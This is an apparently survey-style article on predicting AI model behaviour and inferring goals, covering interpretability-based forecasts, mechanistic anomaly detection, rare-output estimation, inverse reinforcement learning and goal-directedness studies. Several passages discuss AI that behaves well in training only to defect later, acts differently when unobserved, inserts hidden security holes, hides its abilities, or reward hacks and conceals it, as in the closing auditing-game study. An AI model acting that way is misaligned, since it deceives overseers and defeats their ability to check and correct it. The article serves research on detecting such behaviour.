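Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules fitted the training data.

- The counting rule labels a string true if o(n) = c(n).
- The nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no bracket closes before it has opened.

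| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | true | true | yes |
|)) | false | false | yes |
|)( | true | false | no |

The models differed in their numbers of layers and attention heads, the random numbers used in training, and weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameters. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kinds. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings like the last one in the table, which the counting rule labels true and the nesting rule labels false.

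On the test strings, 66 models answered "true" every time, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 answered "false" at least 90% of the time, but only three did so every time. Models with similar answers form clusters, but many three-layer models fell between the rules, although Li and colleagues describe rule-following as all-or-nothing.

A third cluster followed a rule the experiment was not designed to test. Eighteen one-layer models labelled a test string true if its first symbol was an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others.

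### An attention pattern on familiar strings

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much information it takes from that token. Li and colleagues looked at these weights at the end of the string, where the model produces its answer. They call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point, as at the third symbol of `())(`. If a head gives the four symbols weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.3 separates the violation from the rest. A head counts as hierarchical if it separates violations in this way on at least 80% of the relevant strings, whether it gives them the higher or the lower weights.

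The researchers could identify these heads from in-distribution strings alone, because many strings that break both rules contain violations. Of the two- and three-layer models with at least one hierarchical head, 96% followed the nesting rule on most test strings, but only 68% of all the models that did so had a hierarchical head. The 96% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all 30 two-layer models with the strongest weight decay learned nesting anyway.

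A harder test is to predict the rule for models that were not used to fit the predictor. Li and colleagues scored this with the AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one version, they fitted predictors on 150 randomly chosen models and tested them on the other 120. In the other, they held out all 30 models with a particular depth and weight decay.

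| Predictor | Random held-out models | Unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who knew how a model was trained, and had tested others trained the same way, could therefore predict its rule better without examining its internal activity. Internal activity became useful when the training settings were new, as they usually are for a developer with a new model. Even then, the predictions, at 0.73, were far from reliable.

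### A pattern that suppresses the rule it predicts

Li and colleagues next tested whether the hierarchical heads help carry out the nesting rule. They made every head give equal weight to all the tokens it could attend to, which removed any attention pattern, and reran the test strings. The effect depended on the type of head.

Violation-detecting heads always favour violations. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the change, as expected if the heads help to apply it. Sign-matching heads favour violations only when the last position is a violation, and otherwise favour the other positions. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more after the change. The sign-matching pattern was therefore a good predictor of the nesting rule, even though the heads made models follow it less. Changing one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

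An internal feature can predict a model's behaviour without explaining what causes it. Li and colleagues compare this to genetic studies that link red hair to painkiller tolerance. An anaesthetist can use the link to predict a patient's tolerance, although dyeing the patient's hair wouldn't change that tolerance. Likewise, an auditor who only wants to know how a lending model will treat unreviewed files can use any reliable sign, but an engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour needs to know what the sign does inside the model. For example, removing the sign-matching heads to weaken the nesting rule would have strengthened it.

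However, this result holds only when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they did for the predictions, erasing the patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule in both types of head. The two classifications differ partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the test strings. The experiment shows that a pattern can accompany a rule and suppress it, but not that this usually happened in the heads used for the predictions.

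Erasing the patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and a model's change in accuracy on those strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its change on the test strings. So an auditor who disables part of a lending model and sees no effect on reviewed files learns little about how that part affects unreviewed ones.

### Turning statements into questions

The second experiment used 79 language models with about 19 million parameters each, which differed almost only in their random seeds. They learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can get this example right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first auxiliary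 is "doesn't" and the main clause's auxiliary is "does".

Li and colleagues looked for an attention head in the first three layers that gave the main auxiliary more than a fifth of its attention on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Such a head appeared in 59 models. Of these, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on the new sentences, and 85% of all the models that followed the rule had such a head. These percentages imply that 45 of the 59 models with the head followed the rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without it. The head helps predict which rule a model will follow, but guessing "main clause" for every model would have been right 67% of the time.

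In every familiar sentence the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that looked for the first auxiliary would have passed the same test. The attention pattern alone does not favour either rule, and researchers know that it predicts the main-clause rule only because they tested many models on the new sentences. Erasing the pattern had almost no effect on the models' choices, so here it neither supported the rule nor suppressed it. Li and colleagues therefore call the suppression in the bracket models an existence proof, not a general result.

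### Transplanting values between prompts

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer each new prompt correctly. They started with a known mechanism for the task. In one task, PriceTag, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A model could do this by computing two intermediate values, "above the lower bound" and "below the upper bound", and answering yes if both are true.

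To find where the model stores a value such as "above the lower bound", the researchers run the model on two prompts and copy part of its internal activity from the first run into the second. If that part holds the value, the answer in the second run should change exactly as the proposed mechanism implies. An algorithm searches for the part that best passes this test.

*Counterfactual simulation* copies the value from the new prompt into k familiar prompts that the model answered correctly, and measures how often the result matches the mechanism:

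score = (1/k) × (number of familiar prompts that give the expected answer).

Suppose a familiar prompt gives a price of 3 and bounds of 5 and 10, so the correct answer is no. The new prompt gives a price of 8 and the same bounds, but in another currency. Copying the value for "above the lower bound" from the new prompt should change the familiar answer to yes. If this happens for 18 of 20 such prompts, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the model did not compute the value properly for the new prompt, so its answer there is less trustworthy.

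*Value probing* takes less compute. It trains a simple classifier to read the value from the same part of the model's activity and uses the classifier's confidence as the score, because an answer should be less reliable when the value is unclear.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two established ones. One uses the probability the model gives its own answer, and the other trains a probe on examples of right and wrong answers, using the model's activity at a fixed place such as the last token of the prompt. Besides PriceTag, the tasks were working out which person a sentence refers to, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions (the MMLU benchmark) and following an instruction. Each task had two out-of-distribution versions, with changes such as a different language, spelling mistakes or rephrased templates. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong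 answers.

The established methods often did as well as the new ones on familiar prompts. The two groups performed differently on the changed prompts, as the AUROC scores for PriceTag show.

| Method | Familiar prompts | Changed currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability (first tokens) | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Value probing | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

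Simulation scored best in eight of the ten changed versions and improved the average by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was usually weaker. The simulation figures in the table depend on knowing which words in the output contain the answer. A version that used the first few tokens instead scored only 0.62 after the currency change.

### Is causal knowledge necessary?

Huang and colleagues conclude that only the internal activity a model uses to produce its answers can reliably indicate how it will behave. The attention heads in the question-forming models are a counterexample, since they predicted the rule even though erasing them changed almost nothing. A causal role is not sufficient either, because Huang and colleagues found that some values in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly. This is probably because the model computes those values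 easily whether or not it answers correctly.

The two results are compatible because the experiments test different kinds of generalization. Li and colleagues generalize across models. A side effect of learning a rule can be a good indicator that a new model has learned it, as long as that model was trained similarly, and their scores fell when the training settings changed. Huang and colleagues generalize across prompts within one model. A correlation that holds on familiar prompts can easily break on new ones, while activity that the answer depends on is more likely to remain informative.

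The first approach needs a population of comparable models whose behaviour on the new inputs researchers have already observed. The second needs only one model, but researchers must first have proposed and confirmed a mechanism. They must also run the model on the new prompt, so they can use this approach to judge an answer but not to forecast behaviour on inputs nobody has yet seen.

They also predict different kinds of failure. Huang and colleagues change the prompts but not the task, so a low score is a sign that the model may be making a mistake. But a lender that follows Rule B makes no mistake by its own rule when it approves an unreviewed file for the fee. The bracket experiment is closer to the lender's case because the counting and nesting models are equally competent and differ only in what they do.

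Lee and colleagues rate four families of interpretability methods against their three standards for explanations and find that none meets all three. They rate attention analysis as failing every standard, including the requirement to predict something new. Li and colleagues' forecasts suggest that the rating on prediction is too harsh, at least when researchers can check an attention pattern against many models.

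### Was this output produced for the usual reason?

An account of a model's ordinary behaviour can also help to judge a single new output. This is the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection, which the non-profit Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed in 2022. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.)

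The proposal's main example is a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the vault's cameras will show, and its owner wants to know whether the diamond will really be there. In the training data, the cameras show a diamond because one is present. If a thief replaced the diamond with a convincing fake, the predicted pictures would look the same, but the prediction would have a different cause inside the system. The owner could therefore detect the theft by checking whether the explanation for the system's predictions on the training data still applies.

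Let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average over the training data. The method first finds an explanation for why f varies over those data. Given a new input x*, it then measures how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the same explanation accounts for.

Let f be 1 if the lender approves a loan and 0 if it refuses, and suppose it approves half of all reviewed files. The usual explanation is that approval depends on whether income minus debt reaches 20. A model that follows Rule B approves an unreviewed file with an income of 50, a debt of 35 and a fee of 3. Income minus debt is only 15, so the usual explanation implies a difference from the average of −0.5. The actual difference is +0.5, so something else must have caused the approval. The applicant with an income of 70, a debt of 40 and a fee of 2 is a subtler case, because both rules approve the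 loan, but on an unreviewed file Rule B does so only because of the fee. A working detector would flag both approvals without the auditor having to think of the review flag beforehand.

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a forum post by a group working on such detectors, describes the aim as flagging outputs produced for "unusual reasons" without requiring a person to understand those reasons. This differs from looking for strange inputs, because a model may handle a strange input in the usual way, or produce an output for an unusual reason when the input looks ordinary.

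The Alignment Research Center hopes the method would catch an AI that behaves well in training only because it expects to benefit later. This case is hard because strategic reasoning would then be part of the usual explanation of the AI's behaviour. The center responds that in training the AI's outputs vary with its beliefs about the world while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, but once it starts to deceive, its outputs vary with its strategy. Whether a detector could tell these two kinds of variation apart is an open question. A warning may also come too late if a single action, or even a temporary shutdown of the system, would be catastrophic.

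Recognising a hidden trigger when it appears should be much easier than finding it beforehand, because the detector has the triggering input. But in the 2022 proposal, the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that it did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and that finding explanations for large models might prove impossible. Practical detectors avoid the need for a definition by measuring how much a model's internal activity differs from its activity in training. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports tests of many such detectors, which discriminated very well on some tasks but not on all. In 2026 the center still describes its work as theoretical research on how to produce formal mechanistic explanations.

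### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Part of that programme concerns behaviour too rare to appear in a sample. Forecasts from the tail of a sample use only a model's outputs, but Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also used the model's internals. They estimated how often a random input makes a particular token the top choice in transformers with one, two and four layers. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

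Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on a model's responses. Two of the methods apply it to the model's inputs, searching for those that produce the target token. The other two extrapolate from the model's internal activity or its output scores. The more successful of these is quadratic logit decomposition.

1. Record the model's final internal activity on n random inputs.
2. Split each record into two uncorrelated parts, a and b.
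3. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² artificial records.
4. Compute the share of these that would produce the target token.

Suppose the token appears only when a and b both take unusual values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs. If the two values are independent, they occur together once in 100 million inputs. A sample of 65,536 will probably contain six or seven of each but no case of both. Pairing every a in the sample with every b produces about 43 cases among 4.3 billion combinations, which matches the true rate. But a and b can be uncorrelated without being independent, and then the estimate can be far off.

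Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's tests, but they still see promise in extrapolation because it doesn't have to find a triggering input. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash, it would be easy to estimate the probability of a chosen result even though nobody could feasibly find an input that produces it. They suggest that one could test for deceptive behaviour by defining a distribution broad enough to include every situation the model might meet, then estimating the probability of a catastrophic output.

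This test could miss Rule B, as the tail forecasts do. If one file in a million is unreviewed, a sample of 65,536 files has about a 94% chance of containing no unreviewed files. In that case, recombining the sampled parts can't produce activity that occurs only on unreviewed files.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) question how Wu and Hilton ranked the methods. Importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring can't handle zeros, so they adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that accepts zeros and lets the user decide how heavily to penalize underestimates.

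They also introduce a new estimator, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare steps. For example, four steps with a probability of 1% each give an overall probability of 1 in 100 million. At each step, the estimator keeps the internal states closest to producing the target token and generates similar ones from a distribution fitted to the model's activity. When over- and underestimates are penalized about equally, it performs better than the earlier methods on the one- and four-layer models and roughly ties with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer one. When underestimates are penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition does best because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor might prefer that bias, but the better score comes from the choice of penalty rather than greater accuracy.

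*Heuristic explanations*, a summary of this line of research, describes the current goal as making predictions that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. Parulekar and Liu describe separate 2026 work by Wu and colleagues in which calculation without samples can outperform sampling, even for rare events. The networks in that work are wide, random and untrained, and their inputs follow a simple known distribution.

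### From small models to agents

None of this evidence comes from an agent that plans, uses tools and works on a task for hours. The bracket transformers have 53,000 to 153,000 parameters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has about 8 billion, but Huang and colleagues tested it on short prompts with checkable answers. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a single dangerous token would be easy to filter out, and that the failures people worry about probably involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world. Two years later, Parulekar and Liu still used the same small models and single-token outputs.

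Counterfactual simulation already works on a model of useful size, so size may not be the main obstacle. But the method needs a known mechanism, and nobody has a confirmed account of how an agent decides which files to change when it repairs a program. Huang and colleagues' MMLU results suggest how well simulation works when little of the mechanism is known. They knew only that the questions share a multiple-choice format. On familiar questions, simulation scored 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 for the model's own probability. With an added distractor, simulation scored 0.81 and the model's probability 0.77. Knowing part of the mechanism can therefore help, but much less than knowing all of it.

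Anomaly detection would produce many false alarms. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, one of which is dangerous, and a detector catches that action but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. A reviewer would have to find the dangerous action among about 10,000 flags. Agents also constantly meet new problems, and many of their unusual reasons for acting will be good.

A developer could copy the bracket experiment by training many variants of one model that take little compute to train, and looking for an internal sign of the unwanted behaviour. But the developer would also have to establish how each variant behaves in the situation of interest. For brackets or loan files, this takes only a few new inputs. For an agent that might misbehave only when it believes nobody is checking, the developer would have to stage that situation convincingly for every variant. A developer who could do that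 could also test the original model directly.

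## From known behaviour to goals

Suppose the developer does test the lending model directly, on both reviewed and unreviewed files, and establishes that it follows Rule B on all of them. The auditor now knows every disposition the model has in deciding loans. But the bank also plans to let the model set fees, and how it sets them will depend on why it follows Rule B. Two explanations fit every loan decision the model could make. It may pursue fee income wherever nobody checks, in which case it will probably raise the fees. Or it may have learned to imitate the bank's loan officers, who approved anything with a decent fee when unsupervised but always set fees from a printed schedule. In that case it will stick to the schedule.

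### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state an agent can reach. Training then searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees the policy and tries to work out which reward function it maximizes. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave some of the first methods for this and identified the main difficulty, called degeneracy, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

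The set has an exact description. A policy π is optimal for a reward R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state. P_a holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state after action a, and P_π holds the same probabilities for the agent's own choices. The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent will collect from there on. The condition is therefore that the agent's choice leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

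A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because both sides are then 0 and any behaviour is optimal. For a single loan decision, the condition requires only that the model's choice have at least as high a reward as the alternative. If the model refuses the loan, the rewards for refusing and approving could be 1 and 0, 100 and 99, or 0 and 0.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour, one under which that behaviour beats the alternatives by the most. This rules out the zero reward, but it is a convention for picking an answer, and the agent's real reward may be among those it discards.

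### Watching an agent in many environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish the ambiguity that experiments can remove from the ambiguity they can't. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding the same constant to every state changes only the scale on which reward is measured, so the agent behaves the same way in every environment. Experiments also can't rule out a reward of zero everywhere, because any behaviour is optimal under it. The remaining ambiguity, which experiments can remove, arises when different rewards produce the same behaviour in the environment the observer chose.

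Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward, which the agent collects whenever one of the shortest paths to x passes through it. An observer can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, then y is rewarding too, and the distances indicate how the two rewards compare.

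An observer who can build any environment out of the same states needs surprisingly few experiments.

1. Offer the agent direct choices between pairs of states, keep the winners and repeat until only the best state remains. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state s, offer a choice between staying in s and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.
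3. Adjust α until the agent is about to switch. If the worst state counts as 0 and the best as 1, the reward of s is 1 − α.

One environment can present all the choices of a round at once. With 100 states, finding the best state takes about 7 rounds, finding the worst takes another 7, and estimating every other reward to within 0.01 takes 7 more. By contrast, when Amin and Singh tried to recover the rewards in a 10 × 10 grid, where the largest reward was 10, from a single maze, even their best attempt was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

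This idea suits audits of AI systems because auditors can run a model in thousands of environments, which is harder to do with a person or a mouse. But the method assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment and has the same reward throughout. If a model recognised experiments and behaved differently in them, the observer would infer the wrong reward.

### Rewards that differ only in a new environment

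According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most earlier work aimed to mimic good behaviour in the environments already observed. Several rewards may fit that behaviour, but this ambiguity is harmless there because they all recommend it. It becomes a problem when the environment changes. Suppose a lender approves a type of loan on which 10% of borrowers default. Refusing always brings a reward of 0, and two different rewards for approving fit the lender's behaviour.

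| | Borrower repays | Borrower defaults | Average at 10% defaults | Average at 50% defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 1 | −4 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Second reward | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

In normal times, a lender with either reward approves loans. In a recession that raises defaults to 50%, a lender with the first reward stops lending, but one with the second keeps lending because it gains only from defaults.

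Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, for any list of average rewards for actions in the new environment, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and also produces that list for every state and action whose consequences have changed in probability. The result requires rewards that can depend on what happens after an action, as they do in the table.

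Looking inside the agent might not help. Skalse and colleagues show that the same ambiguity would remain even if an interpretability tool could read off the exact long-run value that the lender assigns to each action. In the table, both rewards give approval a value of 0.5, so the auditor would need the separate values of repayment and default.

Choices between complete sequences of events can supply these. A common model of imperfect choice gives the probability of preferring sequence 1 to sequence 2 as

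e^(βG₁) / (e^(βG₁) + e^(βG₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are their total rewards and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better one. With β = 1, an agent that prefers a repaid loan to a default 73% of the time values it 1 point higher, and one that prefers it 95% of the time values it about 3 points higher. With unlimited comparisons of this kind, including comparisons of short fragments, an observer can recover the reward of every possible event. An agent that never erred would reveal less, because its choices would show only the order of its preferences. The method works only if the agent's errors really follow the formula.

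### When the agent may be bad at pursuing its goal

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the observer knows how the agent errs. They call whatever turns a reward R into behaviour a planner, p, so the agent's policy is π = p(R). The observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R. The paper is about people, whose mistakes are systematic, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

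In the simplest case, one agent maximizes R and another minimizes −R. If approving a loan brings a fee of 3 and refusing it brings nothing, the first agent approves because 3 is greater than 0, and the second approves because −3 is less than 0. They will act alike in every other environment too, so Amin and Singh's experiments can't separate them. Several quite different pairs fit a lender that follows Rule B.

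| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever Rule B prescribes, 0 for anything else |
| Chooses the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever Rule B prescribes, 0 for anything else |
| Follows Rule B whatever the reward | Zero, or any other reward |

The last row shows that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner.

A preference for simpler explanations does not rule out these pairs, though most people would call them contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Turning a pair (p, R) into its mirror image takes little more than two minus signs, so the two programs are about equally long. The pairs in the table are also about as simple as a pair can be. Applying a planner to its reward gives the policy, so no pair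 can be much simpler than the policy, and a short addition to a program for the policy produces each pair in the table.

Simplicity misleads us only if the explanation we would consider reasonable is also more complex than these. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is. They point out that a faithful account of human irrationality would need a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and sometimes within one person. The argument also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since for any explanation one can invent a language that makes it short.

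They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that no observation of behaviour can supply these assumptions. We constantly use such assumptions when we judge other people.

An auditor who only wants to predict behaviour can ignore part of this problem. Maximizing R and minimizing −R lead to the same actions everywhere, so confusing them does no harm until someone tries to give the agent what it supposedly wants. Other confusions do affect predictions. Suppose a model writes code with a security hole. It may have tried to write secure code and made a mistake, or it may have inserted the hole deliberately. Both explanations fit the code, but a more capable successor with the same goal would leave fewer holes in the first case and hide them better in the second.

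An auditor of an AI system knows more about the planner than an observer of people does. Developers know what training rewarded, and they can test separately whether the model can write secure code. If it nearly always does so when asked, incompetence is a less plausible explanation for its insecure code. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model hiding its ability would also fail.

### Known goals and unknown beliefs

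An observer who knows an agent's goal and can count on it to plan competently may still be unable to predict its choices, because they also depend on its beliefs. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI has to choose between two treatments after a new drug gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows the two sets of beliefs that fit all the old data, for five equally common types of patient. Each cell shows whether the first treatment works and whether the second does.

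| Type | Blood pressure before the drug | Before the drug | With the drug, beliefs A | With the drug, beliefs B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | poor | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | poor | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | good | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | poor | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| Share helped | | 2/5, 3/5 | 1/5, 4/5 | 4/5, 2/5 |

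Beliefs A and B differ only about types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has observed with good blood pressure. An AI with beliefs A chooses the second treatment, while one with beliefs B chooses the first.

Theorem 1 in the paper gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule a decision out. Let Y be the outcome, scored from 0 to 1, let c be what the AI sees of the case, and let z be the value at which the new situation fixes some variable, here good blood pressure. For each decision d, the old data supply three numbers: r_d is the share of cases in which both c and z held, m_d is the average outcome in those cases, and u_d is the share of cases in which z did not hold. The observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some alternative d satisfies

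m_d r_d / (r_d + u_d) > (m_d* r_d* + u_d*) / (r_d* + u_d*).

The left side counts the unseen outcomes as failures for d, and the right side counts them as successes for d*. If the AI sees nothing about the individual patient, both denominators equal 1. The second treatment would rule out the first only if 2/5 exceeded 1/5 + 3/5, but it falls short by 0.4. The first would rule out the second only if 1/5 exceeded 2/5 + 3/5, but it falls short by 0.8.

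The inequality is hard to satisfy. Suppose z held in a share p of the old cases under either decision, and the success rates in those cases were s for d and s* for d*. The inequality then becomes p(s − s*) > 1 − p. Since s − s* can't exceed 1, p must be greater than one half. If z held in half the old cases or fewer, the observer can't rule out a decision under z, however badly it turned out.

The theorem assumes that the AI's beliefs about the old environment are correct and that its goal is known. It also assumes that the AI acts as if it had a causal model of its environment and chose whatever that model predicts will give the highest average Y. The old data must include every decision in every kind of case, and the change must fix z at a known value and leave everything else as it was.

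Bellot and colleagues relax some of these assumptions. If the AI learns that something about a variable has changed but not how, the observer can never rule out any decision. They also consider an AI that pursues a proxy, its own notion of health, which counts at least 90% of the truly healthy patients as healthy. The guaranteed advantage of the second treatment over the first then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. This bound is 0.9 times a probability, minus 1, so it can never be positive and could not rule out a decision in any version of the example. Ruling one out would take a stronger assumption about the proxy, and goal misgeneralization gives reason to doubt such assumptions. Observing the AI in several environments tightens the limits, much as it does for an unknown reward.

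### Two views of what a goal is

How much of this ambiguity matters depends partly on what a goal is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we understand people and other systems by treating them as if they had beliefs and goals, which he called the intentional stance. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description is useful because it helps us predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whether or not they actually have that belief.

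On this view, the evidence that a model has a goal is that the goal successfully predicts its behaviour, especially in new situations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which follows Dennett in assessing a supposed goal by how well it predicts an agent's behaviour. If two goals predict the same behaviour in every situation, there may be no fact about which one the agent has.

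Others say a system has a goal only if something inside it represents the outcome and guides its choices. Two lenders could make identical loan decisions in different ways. One applies Rule B as a fixed rule. The other calculates the fee income from each option and, when no supervisor will look, picks the one that earns more. On the representational view, only the second has fee income as a goal. The evidence would be an internal feature for fee income and an experiment showing that changing it changes the decisions, as swapping Texas for California changed "Austin" to "Sacramento".

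Arghal and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on behaviour alone. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and a system with a harmful goal may behave well while that is useful. A follower of Dennett could accept both points. The right attribution has to predict what the system does when good behaviour stops being useful, so the second case shows only that the observer has seen too little of its behaviour. In practice, though, an auditor wants to know about a harmful goal before then, which is a good reason to examine the system's internals.

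Internal evidence won't settle every question either. It can distinguish a fixed rule from a calculation of consequences, but whether the calculation maximizes R or minimizes −R is a matter of description. For example, a route planner can store the length of each path and choose the smallest number, or store the negative of the length and choose the largest, and its goal is the same in both cases.

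### Whether current models pursue goals consistently

A search for a model's goal can succeed only if the model pursues something fairly consistently. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to achieve a goal stated in the prompt:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

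In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, which it could measure as often as it liked with an inaccurate instrument. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could measure a block as a separate task, and used the result to simulate how tall a tower it was capable of building. If random choice gives 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and its actual tower is 17 cm high, it has gained 2 of a possible 3 cm and scores 2/3. A weak model can therefore score 1 if it uses its abilities fully.

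Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was only a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then took one per block. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and mostly also in how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Urging one model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what it could do.

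The stable ranking suggests that effort is a lasting disposition of a model, at least on tasks with blocks, but it provides little evidence about which goals the model has. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that training may have taught models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring carefully. A score of 2/3 could therefore mean that the model pursues the tallest tower with limited effort, or that it fully pursues a tall tower built in few steps, so the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann described also arises in a real measurement.

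Arghal and colleagues studied one model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through small grids towards a goal square. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or exchanging its start and goal, did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. In another grid, one of two equally short routes passed a useless key, and the model picked up that key in 67% of runs.

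The last grid closely resembles Amin and Singh's maze with squares x and y. By their reasoning, the key has some small value for the model beyond reaching the goal. But an agent that always maximized its reward would take the key every time the routes tied, so the preference is noisy at best. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games and did not fully suppress the association here. A description of the model as pursuing only the goal square predicts most of its moves, but not its preference for the key.

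They also tried to separate the model's goal from its beliefs by training a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed map had about 75% of squares correct and usually placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the agreement may be chance, since more than one of the four possible moves is often optimal.

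On the representational view, this evidence is still incomplete. When the researchers altered the model's activity at a single layer, at the positions where they had read the map, its moves did not change. The moves changed only when they altered all layers at once, and only at the tokens that describe the grid or just before the move. Arghal and colleagues therefore leave open whether the map they decoded causes the model's choices.

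Neither experiment shows whether the most capable current models have stable goals. Everitt and colleagues ran theirs in March and April 2025 and left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies. The other experiment tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, on a simple task. In both studies the researchers wrote the goal into the prompt, so they knew what the model was supposed to pursue. An auditor who suspects a goal that nobody wrote down has no known goal to compare the findings with, unless researchers planted one.

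## Inferring a goal from particular cases: planted-goal audits and incident investigations

When researchers plant a goal in a model, they can check whether an investigation finds it. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden problem, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They planted the goal of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to get high scores in training, and trained the model to keep it secret. Three of four teams found the goal.

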